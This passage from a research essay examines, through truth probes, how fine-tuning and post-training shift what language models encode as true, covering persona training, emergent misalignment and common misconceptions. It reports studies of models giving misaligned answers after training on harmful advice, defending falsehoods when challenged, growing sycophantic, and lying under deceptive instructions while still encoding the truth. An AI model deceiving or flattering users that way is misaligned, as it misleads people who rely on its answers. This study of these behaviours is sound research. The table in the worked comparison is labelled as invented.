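If these increases are genuine, fine-tuning can change how a model encodes claims that its training data never mentions. Post-training could then do this for the knuckle claim even if no dialogue mentioned knuckles. Accurate medical advice might lower the readings for popular myths, as bad advice raised them for conspiracy theories, but Sturgeon and colleagues did not test this.

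Emergent misalignment may not be robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and suggests that it may partly reflect these artefacts rather than a stable change in representation. However, earlier work described in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* found similar directions associated with misalignment in independently trained models, and intervening on these directions affected the models' behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on insecure code instead of medical advice. Only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned, but denials of atrocities still rose by 0.23.

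Open Character Training is more like ordinary post-training, since its purpose is to shape an assistant. It raised the persona's falsehoods and, unlike persona fine-tuning, also lowered truths that the persona's era would have rejected, such as continental drift. Post-training would likewise have to lower the knuckle claim if the base model encodes it as true. The drop in rejected truths was small, however. In Qwen3-8B, they fell by 0.036 relative to the accepted ones, and the change had the expected sign for only 10 of the 15 personas. The drop was roughly twice as large in Llama.

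### Defending claims that are still encoded as false

The last two columns of the table come from tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The researchers wrote the false claim into the model's previous reply, then answered, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

The model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin usually backed down when challenged. On the aether, for example, it replied in character that the subject was beyond its competence. The researchers take such retractions as a sign that the model was only weakly committed to the persona's beliefs. But the system prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so the model may just have been portraying him faithfully.

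Models from Open Character Training defended their persona's false beliefs much more often. According to Sturgeon and colleagues' blog post summarising the work, they almost never defended the matched era-false claims. Their stubbornness was therefore specific to the persona, which is better evidence that the training had instilled the persona's outlook.

The harmful-advice model was less selective. The 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories, and the rates were high in every one, including plain facts. The model often defended claims like "Paris is the capital of Germany", although training had hardly changed how it encoded them. For these claims, training changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true. Across the categories, the lift had no clear relationship to how often the model defended a claim.

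This model defended 55% of the false claims but only 35% of true ones, whereas the original model defended true claims more readily. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model trained on bad advice was especially committed to the falsehoods. The training may instead have taught it to prefer wrong answers. To do that consistently, a model would still have to encode which answers are true and which are wrong.

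Probe scores and behavior agreed slightly better for the personas than for harmful advice. Across 1,800 statements that people in the personas' eras believed, the fine-tuned models were somewhat more likely to defend a statement if training had raised its probe score. The correlation was only 0.15, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### What a score near the middle means

After persona fine-tuning, the era-believed statements had an average calibrated score of +0.43. The lift was only 0.05, so the chat model must have already placed these falsehoods close to halfway between ordinary false and ordinary true statements before it learned any persona.

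On the raw scale, the same group of statements seems much more clearly false, averaging −1.44 at layer 30 against about +2.0 for simple truths such as the Sun being larger than the Moon. But Sturgeon and colleagues trained the original probe on plain text and applied it to text in a chat template, which shifts the scores. They say in their blog post that they rely on differences between scores for this reason. Whether the aether claim counts as "represented as false" depends on the scale used.

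An average near the middle could mean that the model is unsure about most of the statements, or that it is confident some are true and others are false. A sample record on the data page for *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives the era-believed statements for Darwin an average raw score of −2.35, with a standard deviation of 5.14. If the scores were normally distributed, about a third of the statements would score above zero. The averages for each persona don't show which outdated beliefs those are.

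The probe may also respond to plausibility. A chemist might reject both a discarded theory and the claim that Paris is in Germany, but still find the theory more plausible. A probe trained on simple facts might place the theory between truth and falsehood for the same reason. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They also trained a probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the persona would say, but the result doesn't show whether the probe tracks belief or plausibility.

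Frequency in text is a less convincing explanation. Before persona training, the era-believed and era-false statements had nearly the same average score. If the probe scored claims higher because they had been widely asserted, the era-believed statements should have scored higher. But the era-false set also includes some old myths, so the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect of frequency.

Marks and Tegmark describe a related property that a probe could pick up, the close association between words such as "Beijing" and "China". "Aether" and "light waves" are also closely associated, whether or not a sentence connecting them is true.

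Wording can also affect a probe's results. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, translations and unusual word order, then trained new probes on the altered versions. The probes separated true from false less well as the statements became less like pre-training text, which the researchers measured by how poorly the model predicted the words. The same happened with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA and with exam questions that the model answered correctly. Old-fashioned wording could therefore move a statement's probe score closer to the middle even if the model has no particular doubt about its content.

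Context can also produce a protection gap. When Sturgeon and colleagues put 32 biographical facts about an unnamed persona in Llama's prompt, the raw gap was +0.88. It was +0.67 with facts about other personas and +0.33 with neutral encyclopaedia-style facts. Much of the effect in Llama therefore had little to do with the particular person's beliefs. In Qwen3-8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

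### Measuring along a direction that has turned

Training on harmful advice also rotated the truth direction. In Llama at layer 56, the directions before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, or an angle of roughly 55 degrees. For persona fine-tuning at layer 30, the similarity was 0.97. Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary cosine similarity can make two probes look more different than they are in practice. Still, the persona result suggests that retraining a probe on a model that has changed little gives almost the same direction.

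If training turns the truth direction far enough, the old probe and a retrained one can disagree about whether a claim has moved. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the truth direction turns from (1, 0) to (0.58, 0.81). If training moves a claim by (0, 1), the old probe measures a change of 0 and the new one measures 0.81, but if it moves the claim by (0.81, −0.58), the old probe measures 0.81 and the new one measures 0.

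A retrained probe compares a claim with the statements that the trained model now separates as true and false, but the probe may also have learned some other difference between those statements. The old probe keeps the measure fixed but may no longer separate true from false very well.

Sturgeon and colleagues used retrained probes for their main results on harmful advice, then repeated the measurement with the original probe and calibration. The lift for denials of atrocities increased from 0.29 to 0.48, and it also increased in both Qwen models they tested. They conclude that these claims moved along the original truth direction and that the rotation did not produce the lift.

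The check is less decisive than it seems. If the old probe had largely stopped separating true from false in the trained model, scores for false and true claims would both move towards the middle of its scale, and falsehoods that started near 0 would end near 0.5. The reported old-probe results cover two historical categories in three models, and all six increases are between 0.45 and 0.56. Scores for plain facts from the same probe would help show whether the model's representation of the historical claims had really changed. If the score for "Paris is the capital of Germany" had also risen by half the scale, the probe would no longer be a useful measure of truth, but if it had stayed near 0, the case for a real change would be strong.

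The choice of probe made an even larger difference for Open Character Training. In Llama at layer 56, the protection gap was +0.201 with a retrained probe and +0.04 with the original one. When the researchers kept the original direction but recomputed the two reference means in the trained model, the gap became +0.39. They attribute the +0.04 result to the original probe's old calibration.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the protection gap, so the jump from +0.04 to +0.39 must come mostly from a smaller distance between the reference means. Era-believed and era-false statements had similar scores to begin with, which implies that this distance had shrunk to roughly a tenth of its earlier size. If ordinary true and false statements are that close together along the old direction, a large gap measured in units of that distance isn't good evidence that the model represents the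 persona's beliefs as true.

The researchers also checked whether the retrained probe had merely learned to recognise the historical topics. They removed the direction that distinguishes era-believed from era-false statements, and 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen3-8B, which supports the retrained probe's result.

In Qwen3-8B, which persona method had the larger gap depended on the probe. With retrained probes, the gap was +0.089 for Open Character Training and +0.047 for persona fine-tuning. With the original probe, the gaps were +0.050 and +0.089, respectively. Comparisons between a base model and its chat model could have the same problem if post-training has rotated the truth direction, and would need to report results from both probes.

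### Starting from a chat model

The main limitation for common misconceptions is that Sturgeon and colleagues started from chat models. Meta had finished post-training Llama 3.3 before the first measurement. The experiment shows what further fine-tuning can do to the encoding of a false claim, but it can't show whether Meta's post-training had already shifted the encoding of the aether claim or the knuckle claim.

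How much a persona changes what a model encodes as true may also depend on the model's earlier training. Chat models have typically learned to follow instructions to play a role, so they may be unusually good at asserting a character's beliefs without encoding them as true. A base model has not had that training, so learning to speak as an assistant could change its encodings more than learning to speak as Darwin changes a chat model's.

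## Testing common misconceptions directly

Sturgeon and colleagues could measure how persona training changed outdated beliefs, but not how Meta's earlier post-training had changed them. A direct test would run common misconceptions through a base model and the chat model made from it, and record where each one falls along a truth direction learned from other statements. A literature search found no study that reports this result for each misconception. Researchers have trained probes on misconceptions in single models and compared how base and chat models answer questions about them. Neither shows where a misconception lies relative to ordinary facts before and after post-training.

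### Probes trained on misconceptions

The best-known early attempt is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which studied Meta's base model LLaMA-7B. The researchers turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, labelled each as truthful or not, and trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head. *DePass* (2025) describes similar probes on whole activations in several Llama and Qwen models, with accuracy often above 90% in the middle-to-late layers. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), truth probes often do better than asking the model. Part of that advantage probably comes from the labelled examples, as Casper warned.

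A probe trained on misconceptions learns whatever separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, so high accuracy is little evidence of which ones the model represents as true. Suppose a base model encoded every popular myth as true and every correction as false. A probe trained on those items would be just as accurate, but its direction would be opposite to that of a probe trained on statements about cities and countries. The probe therefore has to be trained on statements that are neither misconceptions nor corrections of them.

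AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, come closer to the needed comparison. They asked base and post-trained models from six families whether claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, were true or false. They measured discernment as how much higher a model's probability of answering "False" was for false claims than for true ones, on a probit scale. Discernment ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 in the base models and from 1.11 to 2.34 in the post-trained models. If the average probabilities for false and true claims are equally far from 50%, a discernment of 0.85 corresponds to a 66% probability of answering "False" for false claims and 34% for true ones. At 1.40, the figure for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with Tülu-3 post-training, the probabilities are 76% and 24%.

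The post-trained models were better at telling true political claims from false ones. But the test measures only what the models say, and many of the claims, such as one about Connecticut's revenue from slot machines, are too obscure to be common misconceptions.

### TruthfulQA before and after post-training

Post-training has not always improved answers about misconceptions. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained three Pythia models and LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with one of two preference methods. The models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

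The 25% fall seems to be relative, since the paper calculates its other averages that way. Guessing among the four or five options would give 20% to 25% accuracy, so a model that started at 32% would end up near chance. These small models may have had little accuracy to lose.

Later models show the opposite trend. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives multiple-choice accuracies for several base models and their final chat models. MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, serve as comparisons.

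| Model | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat | MMLU, base | MMLU, chat | ARC-Challenge, base | ARC-Challenge, chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, Meta's post-training | 41% | 58% | 64% | 67% | 77% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1, Tülu-3 post-training | 41% | 48% | 64% | 64% | 77% | 78% |
| Mistral | 39% | 54% | 58% | 58% | 73% | 78% |
| OLMo-2 | 38% | 45% | 56% | 57% | 68% | 76% |
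| Qwen2.5 | 62% | 68% | 71% | 71% | 89% | 89% |

In Llama with Meta's post-training and in Mistral, scores on TruthfulQA rose by 17 and 15 points, while scores on the other two benchmarks rose by no more than 6. Something in their post-training seems to have affected misconceptions in particular. OLMo-2's results don't suggest this, because its score on ARC-Challenge rose as much as its score on TruthfulQA. Format could also account for some of the gains, because the base models answered in a plain format and the chat models in a chat template.

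Where scores exist for each stage, the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. OLMo-2 reached 45% at that stage and finished at 45%, while Tülu-3 reached 50% and then fell to 48%. Li and colleagues trace the decline in their models' scores to the same stage, so the example replies used in fine-tuning probably matter more than post-training itself. Their models also agreed more with stereotypes, and Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with users. That inclination might also have lowered their TruthfulQA scores.

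### Choosing the statements

For each topic, a direct test needs at least three statements:

- a misconception, such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis"
- an unpopular falsehood on the same subject, such as "Cracking your knuckles causes deafness"
- a truth on the same subject, such as "The sound of a cracking knuckle involves gas in the joint fluid"

If post-training lowers the probe scores of all false claims about health, the unpopular falsehood's score will fall along with the misconception's, so only the difference between the two shows an effect specific to misconceptions. The true claim's score shows whether post-training has lowered the scores of all claims about knuckles, including true ones.

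TruthfulQA is the obvious source of items, but its questions need rewriting as statements, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of its reference answers are wrong or outdated. It has also been public since 2021, so developers may have trained chat models on its questions. Other sources can reduce dependence on it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a set of misconceptions already written as statements. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) filtered out the topics in this set that overlap with TruthfulQA. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) uses myths from a popular psychology book, such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained.

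A classifier should not be able to label the statements from their wording alone. TruthfulQA's correct answers often deny something, so a classifier could do well by spotting denials, without any information about truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training a classifier on the words alone. On Marks and Tegmark's test of transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, the wording-only classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97. If a wording-only classifier did much better than chance on the misconceptions and their matched falsehoods, the researchers would need to rewrite the statements.

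### Matched checkpoints and matched text

The models needed for this test are public. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several base models with their final versions and concludes, as its subtitle states, that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. For OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus 1.5 8B, from the Swiss AI initiative, it also uses the checkpoints that the developers released after each stage. OLMo 3 7B is especially useful because one version was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The paper's general conclusion about readouts doesn't show where the knuckle claim lies, but testing that claim on the same checkpoints could.

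Tracking probes and answers through these stages can separate changes that a single comparison would combine. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) did this for information that a model must track within a prompt. In OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning cut failures to recall the information from 194 to 58 out of 400, and probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953. Both hardly changed after that. In an OLMo 3 model trained on code by reinforcement learning, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, but the accuracy of retrained probes showed no trend. The second pattern is consistent with a change in the readout, although the lack of a detectable trend doesn't prove that the encoded information stayed constant.

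Every checkpoint should receive the same raw text, without instructions or a template. A second condition should put the same statements into the chat template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) addressed a similar problem when comparing Llama 3.1 8B with its instruct model by adding a condition for the instruct model that kept the template but used the base model's phrasing, so that phrasing could not explain any difference. In that condition, nine of the ten attention heads with the strongest late effects were the same in both models.

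### Which probes to use, and at which layer

The test needs one probe trained on the base model and another trained on each later checkpoint, because neither is enough alone if the direction rotates. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) measured this rotation for a different concept, whether a model detects that it is being tested. Across OLMo's post-trained checkpoints, the probe directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B model) and 0.83 (32B model) with the base model's direction. A comparison that started from the supervised checkpoint instead of the base model would have missed nearly all of the rotation.

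Probe results also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four instruct models. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified negated statements almost perfectly backwards, because they had learned a direction that depends on whether a sentence contains "not". At layer 12, where Du and colleagues computed their truth directions for the same model, that direction and a general truth direction each accounted for about a third of the variation related to truth. The general direction dominated only in later layers. Corrections of misconceptions are usually negations, so it would be risky to test them with a reading from layer 12 alone.

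Even a good probe will misread many individual claims. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps", where the wrong answer is true of somebody else. For the 7B Qwen 2.5 base model, the AUROC stayed below 0.90 even with a million labelled examples. A single reading of the knuckle claim is therefore weak evidence. Scoring several paraphrases of each claim and covering a few hundred topics would make the results more reliable.

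### A worked comparison

The numbers in the following table are invented. The probe scores are calibrated as in the persona experiment, with ordinary falsehoods at 0 and ordinary truths at 1. Each answer is the probability that the model labels the statement TRUE when asked in a separate prompt.

| Statements | Probe score, base | Probe score, chat | Change | Labels it TRUE, base | Labels it TRUE, chat | Change |
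| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misconceptions | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Unpopular falsehoods | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Truths on the same topics | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The quantity of interest is the change for misconceptions minus the change for unpopular falsehoods:

D_probe = (0.35 − 0.60) − (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.20

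D_answer = (0.10 − 0.60) − (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.45

This simplified example assumes that the probe score equals the probability of TRUE for the falsehoods and truths in both models. A misconception with a score of 0.35 should then get TRUE with a probability of about 0.35, but the chat model gives it 0.10. On this assumption, the change in how the misconceptions are encoded explains 0.20 of the 0.45 drop. The remaining 0.25 comes from a readout that gives misconceptions a lower probability of TRUE than their probe scores predict. A pure wrapper would give the same D_answer with a D_probe near 0, while a change in the encoding alone would make both about −0.45. With real data, researchers would have to fit a curve relating scores to answers on the control statements, and the split would depend on how well the curve fitted.

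The precision of D_probe depends on the number of topics. If the paired difference varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval is about −0.27 to −0.13 with 200 topics and −0.38 to −0.02 with 30.

Post-training also changes how a model responds to things that have no bearing on truth, which adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. AlDahoul and Zaki measured this drift using details of a poster's profile, such as their star sign and favourite colour, and widened their intervals to account for it. A misconception study could split ordinary falsehoods by an irrelevant property, such as whether they concern animals or plants, and measure how far post-training moves the two groups apart. If the drift had a standard deviation of 0.04, the interval for 200 topics would widen to between −0.30 and −0.10.

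The average also doesn't show how individual scores changed. The score for every misconception might have fallen by 0.25, or half the scores might have fallen by 0.50 while the rest stayed the same. Publishing the scores for each item would show which of these happened and how many claims crossed the midpoint.

### Instructions can turn the truth direction

D_probe could change even if what the model encodes about arthritis does not, because truth directions depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions learned from the two formats were almost perpendicular across much of the network, and a probe trained on plain statements lost much of its accuracy at some layers when the question was present. Directions learned from differently worded questions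 were closely aligned. The two formats end in different tokens, but replacing the colon with a full stop gave consistent results at the relevant layers. The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence than the near-perpendicular directions, because ordinary cosines can exaggerate the difference between probes.

None of the parameters changed in this experiment, so a rotation between base and chat models isn't necessarily evidence of new knowledge or beliefs. A chat model has learned to treat its input as a request, so it may assess a plain statement as if the prompt had included "Is the following correct?" Researchers could check this by computing the base model's truth direction with that question in the prompt. If that direction matched the chat model's direction for plain statements, the rotation would reflect a change of task. Poulis and colleagues tested only instruct models with two to nine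 billion parameters, so it isn't yet known how strongly base models respond to the question.

Instructions to lie have a larger effect. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be honest, to be deceptive, or neither, then asked them to label statements. For simple affirmative statements, the deceptive instruction cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct labels from 97% to 10%. It also changed which features were active, most sharply around layers 10 to 15. Activations under the honest and neutral instructions stayed similar, so a mild request for accuracy in a system prompt may not affect the comparison much.

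Long and colleagues could predict the model's label from its activations under all three instructions. They infer that the factual information survives and a later step picks the opposite word. Their probes can't establish this, because the researchers trained a new probe for each instruction to predict the label the model was supposed to give. Under the deceptive instruction, that label is the reverse of the truth, so the probe succeeds whether the activations encode the fact or the planned lie. Training a probe under the neutral instruction and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one would be more informative.

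The chat template itself may be only a small problem for probes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on raw text and applied it to new true and false statements in a template. It scored close to the roughly 0.98 that a probe trained in that format could reach. The template shifted the scores but barely changed the direction, and calibrating the scores separately in each format removes a constant shift. However, Slocum and colleagues found that their probes scored implanted falsehoods as more clearly true in multiple-choice questions than in chat transcripts. The task the model is given seems to matter more than the template's markers. If D_probe were −0.20 on raw text and near zero in the template, or the reverse, reporting a single answer would be a mistake.

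### Truth and how often people write a claim

The other main threat is that a truth probe may partly measure how common a claim is. *Truth-value judgment in language models* notes that many criticisms of truth probes are about confounds like this. Minimal pairs like those of Wu and Wei don't remove the problem. "United States Army" and "United States Marine Corps" may be equally common as answers, but people are much more likely to have written the true sentence about Bruce Darnell than the false one.

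Marks and Tegmark's success in steering with text that was merely likely or unlikely is some evidence for such an effect. But their results on negated sentences suggest that it isn't large, as do the similar starting scores that Sturgeon and colleagues found for era-believed and era-false statements.

Subtracting the change for unpopular falsehoods doesn't protect against this confound, because they differ from misconceptions precisely in how often people write them. Suppose the raw probe score is

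s = t + a·f

where t is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones, f is 1 for common claims and 0 for rare ones, and a is the weight the probe gives to frequency. If the reference statements are common truths and rare falsehoods, their raw scores are 1 + a and 0. The calibrated score of a misconception is then a/(1 + a), and that of a rarely stated truth is 1/(1 + a).

If post-training reduces a from 0.5 to 0.25, misconceptions fall from 0.33 to 0.20 and unpopular falsehoods stay at 0. D_probe is −0.13, although t has not changed for any claim. But rarely stated truths rise by the same amount, from 0.67 to 0.80. Adding a fourth set of statements, true but seldom written, would therefore reveal the problem, because those truths would stay at 0.67 if post-training changed only the misconceptions.

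Such a shift is quite plausible. AlDahoul and Zaki found one for a different feature, the occupation of the person who posted a claim. In OLMo-2 32B, probes could read the poster's job almost perfectly at every training stage, and the direction for low-status jobs stayed broadly the same. In the base model, that direction pointed slightly away from "false" (cosine −0.24), but this alignment disappeared at supervised fine-tuning. The model still represented the job but used it differently. A chat model could likewise still represent that a claim is widespread without this making it more likely to represent the claim as true. That would count as rewiring or a wrapper depending on whether the change came before or after the activations that the probe reads.

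The developers of OLMo and Apertus disclose what their base models trained on, so researchers could count how often those texts assert the knuckle claim and how often they deny it, instead of guessing. The kind of text matters too. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed news articles in which annotators had marked reported events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false events were spread at random. If networks learn to track truth from such clusters, they should represent a myth that appears in otherwise accurate articles as truer than an equally common myth that circulates mainly on conspiracy sites.

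### Steering a claim back

Probe scores can't show whether the shift in encoding causes the chat model to deny a misconception. Researchers could test this by raising only the truth-direction component of the chat model's activation at the end of the statement, until the score rises from 0.35 to the base model's 0.60. They would then let the model finish and see how it labels the claim.

In the worked example, moving an ordinary falsehood up by 0.25 should raise the probability of TRUE by about 0.25. If the same push raised a misconception's probability from 0.10 to 0.35, its position would matter as much as any other claim's. If the probability stayed at 0.10, the chat model must be overriding the position, perhaps because it classifies the claim as a myth. The push must not be too large, since a large enough one could make a model affirm almost anything. AlDahoul and Zaki scaled theirs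 to the natural difference between low-status and high-status posters. They pushed by twice that difference in both directions and reported the effect per natural difference. In the final OLMo-2 model, this effect was 0.0116 on the probit scale, close to the 0.0137 effect of actually changing the job. They also pushed along 40 random directions of the same length to rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect.

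Researchers should run the same intervention in reverse on the base model, lowering the misconception's score from 0.60 to 0.35. If the base model then became less likely both to label the claim TRUE and to assert it in an ordinary continuation, the position would affect what the model writes and not only how it labels statements.
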